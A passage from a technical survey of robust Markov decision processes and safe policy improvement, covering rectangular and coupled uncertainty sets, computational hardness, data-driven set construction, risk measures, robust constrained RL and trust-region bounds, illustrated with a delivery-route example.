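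Grand-Clément shows that essentially no assumption weaker than rectangularity is enough to give the exact value. The robust Bellman equation gives the right value for every reward function, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set of models is s-rectangular once all their mixtures are included. Some coupled sets do work for restricted problems, such as those where the reward doesn't depend on the next state.

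### When the best policy has to randomise

For a compact (s, a)-rectangular set, some optimal policy is deterministic and needs no memory. A single model in the set can make every action as bad as possible at the same time, so the company gains nothing by randomizing its choice.

This changes if nature's choices for different actions are linked. Suppose a landslide has closed one of two roads, and the company doesn't know which. A delivery pays 1 and a blocked trip pays 0. If the company always takes the same road, the worst case is that this road is closed, and it earns nothing. But if it picks a road by tossing a coin, it delivers half the time whichever road is closed, so its worst-case value is 0.5. An (s, a)-rectangular version of this set of models would allow both roads to be closed at once, and the worst-case value would be 0 under every policy.

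*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2013) developed the theory of s-rectangular sets. If such a set is also compact and convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomise. Grand-Clément bounds the number of actions such a policy needs to randomise between. If a single unknown number determines all the probabilities in a state, and they vary linearly with it, two actions are enough.

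Randomising may be hard to justify to the people affected. Grand-Clément gives the example of a hospital that would have to explain to its doctors why a random number decides part of a patient's treatment. Exact solutions can also be awkward to write down. In one example with two states, two actions and whole-number rewards, the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, about 0.73.

Convexity determines whether the company can learn. Suppose the landslide stays where it is, and the company makes one trip a day with a daily discount of 0.9. Choosing a road by coin toss every day is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. A better plan is to toss a coin on the first day, see whether the chosen road is open, and take the open road from then on. This is worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5 whichever road is closed, which is more than any policy that ignores the past can guarantee.

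If the set of models also includes mixtures, in which each road is open at random on some fraction of days and the two fractions add up to 1, nature can set both fractions to one half. The first trip then reveals nothing useful, and the best worst-case value drops to 5.

| Set, with a fixed model | Optimal policy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| (s, a)-rectangular | Deterministic, no memory | Robust value iteration |
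| s-rectangular and convex | No memory, may have to randomise | Robust value iteration, with a small game to solve in each state |
| s-rectangular, not convex | May need memory | Robust value iteration finds the best policy without memory |
| Coupled | May need memory and randomisation | NP-hard in general |

All the sets in the table are compact. With a coupled set, the best policy can also depend on the starting distribution.

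### A fixed or a changing model

So far, nature has chosen one model at the start and kept to it. The probabilities do stay fixed in some problems, for example if crashes depend on the shape of a bend, but in problems that depend on weather they can change from one step to the next.

In the two-leg case, 0.81 is the correct answer if the model can change during the trip. Then t can be 0.1 on the first leg and 0 on the second, so each leg fails with probability 0.1. The rectangular calculation was too pessimistic only because the company knew that t stayed the same for the whole trip.

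Grand-Clément compares three versions of a changing model, which differ in what nature sees before it chooses:

- **The current state and action.** The worst case is the same as for a fixed model in the smallest (s, a)-rectangular set that contains 𝒫.
- **The current state only.** For a policy without memory, the worst case is the same as for a fixed model in the smallest s-rectangular set that contains 𝒫.
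- **Neither.** With a coupled set, nature has to plan with incomplete information about the state, and the company's best policy may have to change over time.

In the first two versions, some optimal policy needs no memory, even if the set is not convex. If the landslide can move every night, the company can't use yesterday's trip to predict where it is today, and tossing a coin each day is optimal. Planning against a changing model can be easier than planning against a fixed one, because the company has no reason to learn.

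Nested risk measures are closely related to this kind of robustness. For a single trip, the 10 percent CVaR of route A is the lowest average over all models that make any outcome at most ten times as likely. The worst such model has a crash rate of 0.5, which gives 10 − 50 × 0.5 = −15, the same value as before.

*Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) extended the connection to measures such as entropic risk. It lets nature pick any model at each step, but adds to the company's score a penalty that grows with the model's distance from the estimate. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures that distance, the result is a nested entropic risk. For route A with β = 0.01, nature raises the crash rate from 0.05 to about 0.08. The average falls to 6.0, the penalty adds 0.8, and the total is 6.8, as the entropic formula gave directly. The soft version is useful when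 there is no explicit uncertainty set.

The mathematics is the same, but the two interpretations call for different sets. A set that represents ignorance should shrink as the company collects data, whereas the set that corresponds to a CVaR keeps its size because it represents how much the company minds a crash.

### The cost of computing a robust policy

Wiesemann and colleagues proved that robust planning with general sets is NP-hard, even when the planner only has to evaluate a fixed policy. Grand-Clément gives a short proof, adapted from Goh and coauthors, that shows how coupling causes the difficulty.

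A van travels between n towns connected by one-way roads. It starts at a depot in one of the towns and earns 1 whenever it is at the depot. The van makes no decisions; nature sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as usual, but here the probabilities on the roads into each town must also add up to 1. This extra condition couples the towns' probabilities and ensures that the van returns to the depot after at most n steps on average.

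Nature tries to keep the van away from the depot for as long as possible. The lowest conceivable return is 1/(1 − γⁿ), which occurs when the van comes back exactly every n steps. Nature can achieve this only if some round trip visits every town exactly once. Computing the worst-case return therefore determines whether such a trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general even when the set contains only two models, so having few models doesn't necessarily help. The problem is easier if the transition probabilities are known and only the rewards are uncertain, because the expected return is linear in the rewards. A linear program can then often find the best policy, even if the set links the rewards in different states.

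For rectangular sets, the main theoretical question is how the running time grows. Value iteration gives only an approximate solution, and it needs more rounds as γ approaches 1. The usual alternative is policy iteration, which evaluates the current policy exactly and then improves it in every state. Petrik warns that a naive robust version may loop forever. A sound version finds the worst model for each new policy before improving the policy again.

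*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* bounds the number of rounds the algorithm needs for (s, a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities. With S states and A actions, the algorithm stops after at most T × S(A − 1) rounds, where T is roughly (S/(1 − γ)) ln(S²/(1 − γ)). For 100 states, two actions and γ = 0.9, the bound is about 1.15 million rounds, which is large but far smaller than the number of deterministic policies, about 10³⁰. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to about 14 million.

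The algorithm runs in polynomial time for a fixed γ, but each round solves linear programs, and the time these take may depend on how many digits the input numbers have. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the numbers of states and actions. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for a fixed γ and (s, a)-rectangular L∞ sets, which limit how much each probability can change. The paper describes this as resolving an important open problem, partly because the model includes turn-based games between two players.

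*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, 2026) separates the difficulty of choosing a policy from that of finding the worst model. For any compact (s, a)-rectangular set, policy iteration is strongly polynomial if the planner has a subroutine that finds the worst case for a fixed policy. Asadi gives strongly polynomial bounds for this subroutine with L1 and L∞ sets, and hardness results for other L_p sets. The choice of distance can therefore affect how hard the problem is to solve, as well as the guarantee.

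### Long-run averages

In tasks with no natural end, a planner may prefer to maximise the long-run average reward per step, without discounting. For (s, a)-rectangular sets with finitely many models, Grand-Clément shows that some optimal policy is still deterministic and needs no memory. With infinitely many models, there may be no worst one, because their values can approach a lower limit that no model reaches.

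Long-run averages are also very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose a van earns 1 a day until it breaks down for good. Its long-run average is 1 if the daily chance of a breakdown is zero, but 0 if the chance is one in a million, because the van eventually breaks down and earns nothing from then on. An uncertainty set that allows any chance of a permanent breakdown therefore has a worst-case value of 0. With discounting, a one-in-a-million chance would hardly matter.

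*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) studies coupled sets with a fixed model. Its main idea is to learn which model is the true one. The regret of a learning algorithm is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true model. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the loss per step shrinks towards zero, and the paper shows how to turn any such algorithm into a robust-optimal policy. In the landslide example, the company finds the open road after one trip, so its long-run average is 1, compared with 0.5 if it keeps tossing a coin.

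This result has a serious limitation for safety because a long-run average ignores any finite number of early losses. A policy can be optimal even if it wrecks a hundred vans while it learns. It is also impossible to guarantee low regret if a mistake is irreversible and nothing shows in advance which action is the mistake.

### What the worst-case value guarantees

Let P₀ be the true transition probabilities. If P₀ is in 𝒫, then for every policy π

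R(π, P₀) ≥ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The guarantee holds because the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value for any of its members. It doesn't require the policy to be optimal or the set to be rectangular. If the company builds its set from data by a method that produces a set containing the true model with probability 0.95, the bound holds with at least that probability. How to build such a set and how large it has to be are difficult questions.

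With a rectangular set, the guarantee also covers some worlds that are not MDPs. Suppose a van's crash rate depends on brake wear, which the company doesn't record, so no single crash rate is correct. If the rate stays between 0.03 and 0.10 however worn the brakes are, a policy that always takes route A still averages at least 5 a trip.

The theorem requires the set to contain the true model. If the true crash rate is 0.12, route A averages 4, and the calculation that gave 5 doesn't show this. The bound may still hold for a model outside the set, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

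The guarantee also covers only the average return. To limit crashes, the company must combine the uncertainty set with a risk measure or a cost limit. For example, if it wants crashes on at most 2 percent of trips for every crash rate on route A up to 0.10, it can take route A on at most 20 percent of trips, half as many as when it knew the rate was 0.05.

A good worst-case value also doesn't show that a new policy is better than the one already in use, because the worst model for one policy may not be the worst for the other. And if the true crash rate is 0.03, route A would have averaged 8.5, so the company gives up an average of 1.5 per trip for protection it didn't need.

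## Where the set of models comes from

An uncertainty set has to be as small as possible while still containing the true model, because a very large set leaves only the most cautious policies acceptable. The delivery company can centre the set on the frequencies in its trip records, then calculate how far the true probabilities could plausibly be from them.

### A radius from counts

The most common sets limit the L1 distance from the estimate, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard radius for a state and action with n recorded visits:

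√( (2/n) ln( SA · 2^S / δ ) )

S and A are the numbers of states and actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probabilities lie within this distance of the estimates for every state and action at once.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The L1 distance between two distributions is twice the largest difference between their probabilities for any group of outcomes. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance that the true probability exceeds the estimate by more than x/2 is at most e^(−nx²/2). There are 2^S groups for each of the SA pairs of state and action. The union bound adds up the chances for all of them, so the chance of such an error anywhere is at most SA · 2^S · e^(−nx²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for x gives the radius.

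Suppose the company has recorded 100 trips on a route, with 80 on time, 15 late and 5 crashes. It only has to estimate one distribution with three outcomes, so for δ = 0.05 the logarithm is ln(8/0.05) and the radius is 0.32. The worst model within that radius moves 0.16 of the probability from on-time arrivals to crashes, which lowers the average return from 6.6 to −1.4. Reducing the radius to 0.1 takes about 1,000 trips.

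Larger problems need many more visits. With 100 states and two actions, 100 visits to every pair give a radius of 1.25, when the largest possible L1 distance is 2. A radius of 0.1 takes about 15,500 visits to each pair, or 3.1 million in total. Covering 200 pairs at once accounts for only about 7 percent of this, and the 2^S groups account for most of the rest. Petrik and Russell show that the term 2^S shrinks to S if the planner knows in advance how the next states rank by value. About 2,600 visits per pair are then enough for a radius of 0.1.

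### What each distance can rule out

Other distances produce sets of different shapes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a model p from the estimate p̂ is Σ p ln(p/p̂), and the chi-squared distance is Σ (p − p̂)²/p̂. The Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the distance it moves. For the Wasserstein distance in the table, the distance between two outcomes is the difference in their returns. Each radius is just large enough for an estimated crash rate of 0.05 to rise to 0.10. The last two columns give the highest crash rate that the same radius allows when the estimate is lower.

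| Distance | Radius | Estimate 0.001 | Estimate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.05 |
| KL | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Chi-squared | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 2.5 | 0.051 | 0.05 |

The last column matters most for safety. If none of the company's twenty trips ended in a crash, every model in a KL or chi-squared set gives crashes zero probability, however large the radius. Ou and Bi list this as a limitation of such divergences and call the Wasserstein distance a good substitute. Reversing the KL divergence, to Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p), also allows outcomes that are missing from the data.

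An L1 set can still have this problem. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) defines its L1 sets so that they give no probability to outcomes the central model excludes. This restriction makes the set much smaller and is sensible when the excluded outcomes are physically impossible, such as a van jumping across town in one step, but it is dangerous when they are merely rare.

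To build a Wasserstein set, someone has to choose a meaningful distance between outcomes. With the distance used here, a radius of 2.5 lets the average return fall by at most 2.5. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (2024) builds a Wasserstein set around recorded disturbances, with a radius that shrinks as more data are collected.

### Bayesian sets

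A Bayesian planner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over models, and updates it with the data. Petrik and Russell draw many models from the updated distribution and choose the smallest L1 ball around its mean that leaves out at most a fraction δ/(SA) of the drawn models.

Suppose the company initially considers every crash rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After twenty trips and one crash, it can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.21. Route A averages −0.3 at that rate. If the company also has reason to treat 100 earlier trips on similar roads, with five crashes, as evidence about route A, the limit falls to 0.096, where route A averages 5.2.

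The 95 percent now has a different meaning. A set based on Hoeffding's inequality misses the true model for at most one data set in twenty, whatever the true model is. A Bayesian set contains the true model with probability 0.95, given these records and this prior. That is closer to what the company wants to know, but it depends on the prior. If route A is more dangerous than the similar roads, 0.096 may be too low, and twenty trips are unlikely to reveal it.

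### Are robust policies too cautious?

Many researchers object that robust policies give up too much reward to protect against very unlikely models. In experiments that support this objection, Petrik and Russell simulated 200 data sets for one action with five possible next states and calculated a 95 percent confidence lower bound on the value from each. A well-calibrated bound would exceed the true value about 5 percent of the time. The bounds from the Hoeffding and Bayesian sets never exceeded it, so they were lower than necessary.

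One cause is that these sets protect every policy and every possible list of state values, although the planner uses only one of each. For a fixed list, only the average value of the next state matters. The planner can compute this average for each sampled model, take a low quantile, and build a set that contains at least one model whose average is at or below it. Since the values depend on the set, Petrik and Russell's method, RSVF, alternates between solving the robust MDP and enlarging the set until it covers the values the solution produces.

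In the one-step test, the RSVF bound failed about 5 percent of the time, as intended. In two complete MDPs, it was tighter than the other bounds and never failed. An RSVF set can leave out the true model and still give a valid bound, but the bound holds only for the policy the set was built for. The procedure may not terminate, and the planner can then use the Bayesian set. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2019) instead weights the norm, so that the permitted error can differ between next states.

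Rectangularity is another cause, because it lets every estimate be at its worst at the same time. Suppose a trip has ten legs, each with an estimated failure probability of 0.01 that could be as high as 0.05. The estimated chance of completing the trip is 0.90, but it falls to 0.60 in the rectangular worst case, where all ten legs are at 0.05. If at most two legs can differ from their estimates, the worst case is 0.83. Ou and Bi trace this kind of coupled set to "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice", a 2012 paper by Mannor, Mebel and Xu. Planning is tractable if nature chooses the deviations during the run, because the planner can add the number of deviations so far to the state. If nature fixes them in advance, planning is NP-hard in general.

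But the limit of two needs a justification, because if all ten legs cross the same icy pass, their failure rates may well rise together. Factor models suit such cases better because they express the transition probabilities in many states through a few shared unknowns, such as the weather or a patient's genes.

Another reply is to apply a risk measure to the average returns of all the plausible models, rather than using only the worst model. Petrik calls this soft-robust reinforcement learning. With the uniform prior and twenty trips, route A averages 5.5 over all models, 3.2 over the worst half and −1.0 over the worst tenth. The company can choose how much weight bad models get, but it needs a believable distribution over the models.

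Regret measures how much the company could lose by choosing the wrong route, rather than how low the return could be. If the crash rate is between 0.03 and 0.10, route A can return up to 2 less per trip than route B, and route B up to 1.5 less than route A. Taking route A on 43 percent of trips and route B on the rest limits the average loss to 0.86 per trip at either extreme, but lowers the worst-case average return to 6.1, compared with 7 for always taking route B. Robust satisficing, which Ou and Bi also review, sets an acceptable target and selects the policy whose shortfall grows most slowly as the true model moves away from the estimate.

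### Risk measures as sets of models

The match between route A's CVaR and a set of models holds in general. For any distribution of returns, the CVaR at level α equals the lowest average over all models that multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α. The proof is short:

1. If outcome i has probability pᵢ, nature can give it at most pᵢ/α. To lower the average, nature raises the worst outcome to this cap, then the next worst, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1.
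2. No other choice gives a lower average. It would leave a worse outcome below its cap while a better one had positive probability, and moving some probability to the worse outcome would lower the average.
3. Each capped outcome has 1/α times its original probability, so the total reaches 1 once the outcomes used make up a fraction α of the original distribution. The last one may count only in part.
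4. The result is the average over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR.

For route A with α = 0.1, the crash probability rises from 0.05 to its cap of 0.5, which gives −15 as before.

KL sets correspond to EVaR. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the worst average over a KL set of radius θ is the maximum over β of the entropic risk minus θ/β. With θ = ln(1/α), this is the definition of EVaR. A radius of 2.3 therefore gives −34.3 for route A, the 10 percent EVaR. Risk measures cannot account for crashes that are missing from the data because the models in these sets only reweight outcomes, and a crash with zero probability still has zero probability after reweighting.

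Zhang and colleagues extend the link to MDPs, but use "soft robust" to mean that nature pays a penalty for departing from the estimate. They consider risk measures that satisfy monotonicity, translation and a convexity condition, under which mixing two positions never increases risk. For any such measure, there is a penalty D with

score(V) = min over P̂ of ( E[V under P̂] + D(P̂, P) ),

where V is the value of the next state, P is the estimated model and P̂ is nature's choice. If a planner applies this score at every step, the resulting values and optimal policy are the same as those of the soft robust MDP. An ordinary (s, a)-rectangular set is the case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside.

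The equivalence concerns nested risk, so it does not apply to the CVaR or entropic risk of the total return. It also excludes VaR, which is not convex, and sets of models that couple different states.

It can also fail for the usual nested measure if the policy randomises. Zhang and colleagues score each action separately and then average over the policy's choices, whereas the usual measure also includes the randomness of the choice. If the company picks a route by tossing a coin, the 10 percent CVaR is −4 under their definition and −4.75 under the usual one. The two agree for deterministic policies. Zhang and colleagues prove that exact policy gradient methods reach the optimum in finite problems under their definition, but these methods may not do so under the usual one.

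### How much data robust learning needs

Some uncertainty sets describe a difference between the training environment and the real one that more data cannot reduce. For example, a company that trains a driving policy in a simulator may want protection against any road that differs from the simulated one by up to a set amount. More simulated trips give a better estimate of the set's centre but do not shrink the set. Most theory on how much data robust learning needs concerns this case and assumes that the learner can sample any state and action from the simulator.

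For an ordinary MDP, finding a policy within ε of the best takes roughly SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that whether robustness raises this number depends on the distance used to define the set of models. The table compares the bounds with the ordinary case for γ = 0.99. Total variation is half the L1 distance.

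| Set | Samples relative to an ordinary MDP |
|---|---|
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | About a tenth |
| Chi-squared, radius about 1 | About 100 times |
| KL, radius 0.02, rarest outcome 0.001 | At most about 160 times |

Robust learning under total variation never needs more data than ordinary learning, up to logarithmic factors. From any state, the worst-case model can shift some probability to the lowest-value state, so the values of different states cannot be very far apart and are easier to estimate.

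The KL figure comes from Wang and colleagues' upper bound, which depends on the smallest positive transition probability. For very small radii, their bound matches the ordinary one. Once the radius reaches the logarithm of one over that smallest probability, nature can make any possible outcome certain, so the learner only needs to discover which outcomes are possible. On route A, this happens at a radius of 3.0, and 59 trips give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one crash.

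An agent without such a simulator has to learn by acting. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) studies this case and measures robust regret. This is the gap between the best possible worst-case value and the worst-case value of the policy the agent used, summed over all episodes.

### Adversarial training and domain randomisation

Deep reinforcement learning usually replaces the exact worst case with something easier to compute. In domain randomisation, the designer randomly varies the simulator's physical parameters during training. In adversarial training, a second learner controls the disturbances and tries to lower the agent's reward. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) describe how the two learners take turns improving, and note that keeping their abilities balanced is difficult.

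Domain randomisation gives no worst-case guarantee even if training works perfectly, because it maximises the average return over the simulated models. If the crash rate varies evenly between 0.01 and 0.10, the agent chooses route A for its average return of 7.25, although its worst-case return is 5. Adversarial training does aim to maximise the worst-case return, but a learned adversary may miss the worst model. The agent's return against that adversary is then higher than the true worst case, so it can't serve as a guaranteed minimum.

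*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports the worst-case scores below, averaged over ten runs. Higher scores are better, and the number after each simulated robot's name is the number of uncertain parameters. RARL is a well-known adversarial method, and M2TD3 has the same objective but uses a different optimisation method. IWOCS, the paper's own method, solves a series of ordinary reinforcement learning problems.

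| Task | Domain randomisation | RARL | M2TD3 | IWOCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2 | 1.64 | −1.77 | 4.13 | 0.90 |
| Ant 3 | −0.32 | −2.38 | 0.10 | −0.52 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 2.12 | −0.70 | 2.61 | 1.81 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 1.09 | −0.81 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Hopper 2 | 4.68 | 3.34 | 5.33 | 32.68 |

RARL did worst on all five tasks, even though it trains against an adversary. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (2022), which introduced M2TD3, attributes RARL's instability to the adversary constantly changing the environment. The ranking differed in the *RRLS* (2024) benchmark, where RARL had better worst-case scores than domain randomisation on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker and worse ones on the other tasks.

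These benchmarks vary the physics of the simulator, but robots also have faulty sensors and motors. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains more than sixty tasks in which disturbances can affect what the agent observes, the actions it carries out or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and one adversary is a language model that reads the current state and reward and returns a false state. Gu and colleagues found that existing algorithms often did poorly on difficult tasks even when only one part of the interaction was disturbed. An uncertainty set over transition probabilities does not protect against false observations, because the policy would respond to the wrong state.

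### Robust limits on cost

A robust constrained MDP requires every cost limit to hold under every model in the set. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that stays within its battery limit in training but runs out of power and crashes in the real world.

The Lagrangian method is less reliable in the robust problem. With a known model, the planner can combine reward and cost into one signal, r − λc, but here the worst model for reward may differ from the worst model for cost. For example, heavy traffic makes vans late but may prevent serious crashes, while empty, icy roads do the reverse. Wang, Miao and Zou also show that the possible occupancy measures, each taken under its policy's worst model, need not form a convex set. The usual proof of strong duality therefore fails, and there may be no multiplier λ that gives the correct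 value.

*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this drawback. Its algorithm treats the objective as a cost too, and minimises the larger of that cost divided by a large constant and the worst violation of a limit. While the policy breaks a limit, the algorithm mainly reduces the violation. Once the policy meets every limit, it improves the objective.

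If the best policy satisfies the limits with a known margin, the algorithm finds a policy that is within ε of the best and breaks no limit, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². Without a known margin, the number of rounds is proportional to 1/ε⁴, and the policy may violate the limits by up to ε. In four small problems with γ = 0.9, the algorithm ran about two to four times as fast as the previous method. But the theorem gives the number of rounds, not samples, and assumes a subroutine that finds the worst case for each policy.

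Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, prove a sample bound proportional to SAH⁵/ε² for runs of H steps. They also show that policies without memory can be suboptimal even for rectangular sets, because the best last action may depend on how much of its budget the agent has already used. Their algorithm therefore adds the remaining budget to the state. They give an example of one such policy that just stays within its budget if nature fixes the model in advance, but exceeds it if nature adapts the model during the run.

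Their guarantee compares the learned policy only with policies that meet the limit in every possible run. This is a low standard when harm is rare. Suppose the crash rate on route A is at most 5 percent and the company allows crashes on 2 percent of trips. Taking route A on 40 percent of trips meets the limit on average and earns at least 7.2. But a single crash exceeds the limit, so the guarantee compares the learned policy only with always taking route B, which earns 7.

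## Updates that should not make a policy worse

A company with a working policy may want a guarantee that the next version will be no worse than the current one. This is a more modest goal than the best worst-case performance. A learning agent replaces its policy many times, so the guarantee must hold at every update.

### The policy improvement theorem

Most textbooks, including Sutton and Barto's, prove that greedy updates meet this standard. Let V(s) be the value of state s under the current policy π, and let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in s and following π afterwards. A greedy update changes the policy to pick an action with the highest Q(s, a) in every state. According to the policy improvement theorem, this never lowers V(s) for any state.

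To prove it, suppose the agent acts greedily for one step and then returns to π. Its expected return is the largest Q(s, a), which is at least V(s) because V(s) is an average of the Q(s, a). By the same argument at the next state, two greedy steps are at least as good as one, and so on.

The theorem concerns only the average return, so a greedy update can still switch the delivery company from route B to route A, despite the crashes there.

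The theorem also requires exact values. Suppose a van passes two hills on each trip and can drive over or around each one. Driving around both gives a return of 7, and driving over only one gives 8. But each climb heats the brakes, and a van that drives over both hills crashes, for a return of −40. The current policy always drives around. With exact values, the greedy policy drives over the first hill and around the second, which raises the return from 7 to 8.

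Suppose the company has tested each hill separately, with cool brakes, and estimates that going over a hill always saves 1. The greedy policy then goes over both hills and crashes on every trip. The estimate is wrong for a van that reaches the second hill with hot brakes, which never happens under the current policy.

*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives a general bound on how much a greedy update can worsen a policy. If no estimated state value is off by more than ε, the update lowers the value of any state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε, and ε is the largest error in any state, including states with no data.

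Greedy updates can also change a policy faster than people expect. In a typical deep Q-learning setup, *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that a single update changed the greedy action in about 10 percent of states. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates a change that large would take, and their median guess was 1,000.

### The performance difference lemma

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the current policy's average choice:

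A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Kakade and Langford proved that the advantages under the old policy π determine exactly how much better or worse a new policy π′ is:

J(π′) − J(π) = E[ A(s₀, a₀) + γA(s₁, a₁) + γ²A(s₂, a₂) + … ]

J is the average return from the start, and the expectation covers runs of the new policy. The proof uses the fact that A(s, a) is the average of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. Along a run, the discounted terms are

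r₀ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀) + γr₁ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁) + …

Every V except the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, leaving the return minus V(s₀). The average return over runs of the new policy is J(π′), and the average V(s₀) over those runs is J(π).

In the hill example, going over the first hill has an advantage of 1. At the second hill, with hot brakes, driving around would give a total of 8 and going over gives −40, so going over has an advantage of −48. The two advantages add up to −47, which is the change in total from 7 to −40.

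The lemma is hard to use for planning an update because it depends on which states the new policy will visit. Algorithms therefore use a surrogate, L(π′), which combines the new policy's actions with the states the old policy visits. The old policy always reaches the second hill with cool brakes, so both advantages are 1 and the surrogate predicts a return of 9.

### Conservative policy iteration

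Kakade and Langford's remedy is to mix a little of the new policy into the old one:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′

At each step, the agent follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise. If π′ goes over every hill, the average return is 7 + 2α − 49α², while the surrogate is 7 + 2α. The surrogate omits the −49α² term, which comes from trips that go over both hills. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) explains the general case in the same way. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the new policy departs from the old one, so its error comes from runs with two or more departures.

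The mixture beats the old policy if α is below about 4 percent. The best α is about 2 percent, which raises the average return by 0.02. But vans that never crashed under the old policy now crash about once in 2,400 trips.

For any MDP, Kakade and Langford proved that

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × [ Ā − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α)) ].

Ā is the average advantage of π′ over the states that the old policy visits, with later visits discounted. ε is the largest absolute value of the average advantage of π′ in any single state. If Ā is positive, a small enough α guarantees improvement, even if π′ chooses badly in some states.

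The guaranteed steps are tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and we multiply values by 1 − γ to put them in the same range. With γ = 0.99 and Ā = 0.1, the recommended α is 0.00025, or one action in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125.

Kakade and Langford's full algorithm estimates Ā from sample runs and stops when the estimate is too small. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update it makes is an improvement. It must be able to start runs from a chosen distribution of states, which is easy in a simulator and difficult on a road. The algorithm also tries random actions to estimate the advantages. The guaranteed improvement is in the average return from the chosen starting states, and Kakade and Langford acknowledge that the return from the task's actual starting states may not improve.

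### The trust-region bound

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks because each round adds another policy to the mix. Schulman and colleagues extended the bound to any new policy:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4εγα² / (1 − γ)²

In this bound, ε is the largest advantage of any action in any state, again ignoring its sign. The policy change α is the largest total variation distance (half the L1 distance) between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. With two actions, this distance is the change in the probability of either one.

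An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side in every round never lowers the average return. The right-hand side equals J(π) for the old policy π, so its maximum is at least J(π), and the new policy's true return is at least as high as that maximum.

With γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600εα². The surrogate can exceed J(π) by at most 2εα/(1 − γ), or 200εα, so the gain can outweigh the penalty only if α is below (1 − γ)/(2γ), which is about 0.005. If an update changes any action's probability by more than about half a percentage point, the bound cannot guarantee that it improves the policy, regardless of the data. The largest gain the bound can guarantee is about 0.25ε, at α ≈ 0.0025.

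The bound is often far too pessimistic. Suppose the company chooses a route every day with γ = 0.99 and switches completely from route B to route A, which it knows has a crash rate of 0.05. The value rises from 700 to 750. There is only one state, so the surrogate is exact and no penalty is needed. But the bound guarantees only a value of at least −19,050, which is far below the −4,000 that the company would get if it crashed every day.

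Murphy presents a later version by Achiam and colleagues, who also use this kind of bound in Constrained Policy Optimization. The later version replaces the largest policy change with the average change over the states the old policy visits. The limit is still about 0.005 in the best case, but a policy can now change more in a few states if it changes less in others.

Long tasks make the problem worse. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when researchers train language models without discounting, response length takes the role of 1/(1 − γ). *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that, under the classical bound, the surrogate could be off by up to 1,677 when the maximum reward is 1, for a response of 4,096 tokens with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most 0.0001 per token. The paper derives tighter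 bounds, and its method excludes from the update any response that exceeds the divergence limit.

### What TRPO computes

Schulman and colleagues recognised that the theoretical penalty would make learning very slow. Their practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization or TRPO, differs from the theory in three ways:

- It replaces the penalty with a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, which they set to 0.01.
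- The limit applies to the average over visited states, so the policy can change much more in some of them.
- It uses advantages estimated from samples, and the theory ignores the error in these estimates.

A divergence of 0.01 allows an average total variation distance of up to about 0.07. With γ = 0.99, that is 14 times the largest change for which the theorem can guarantee improvement.

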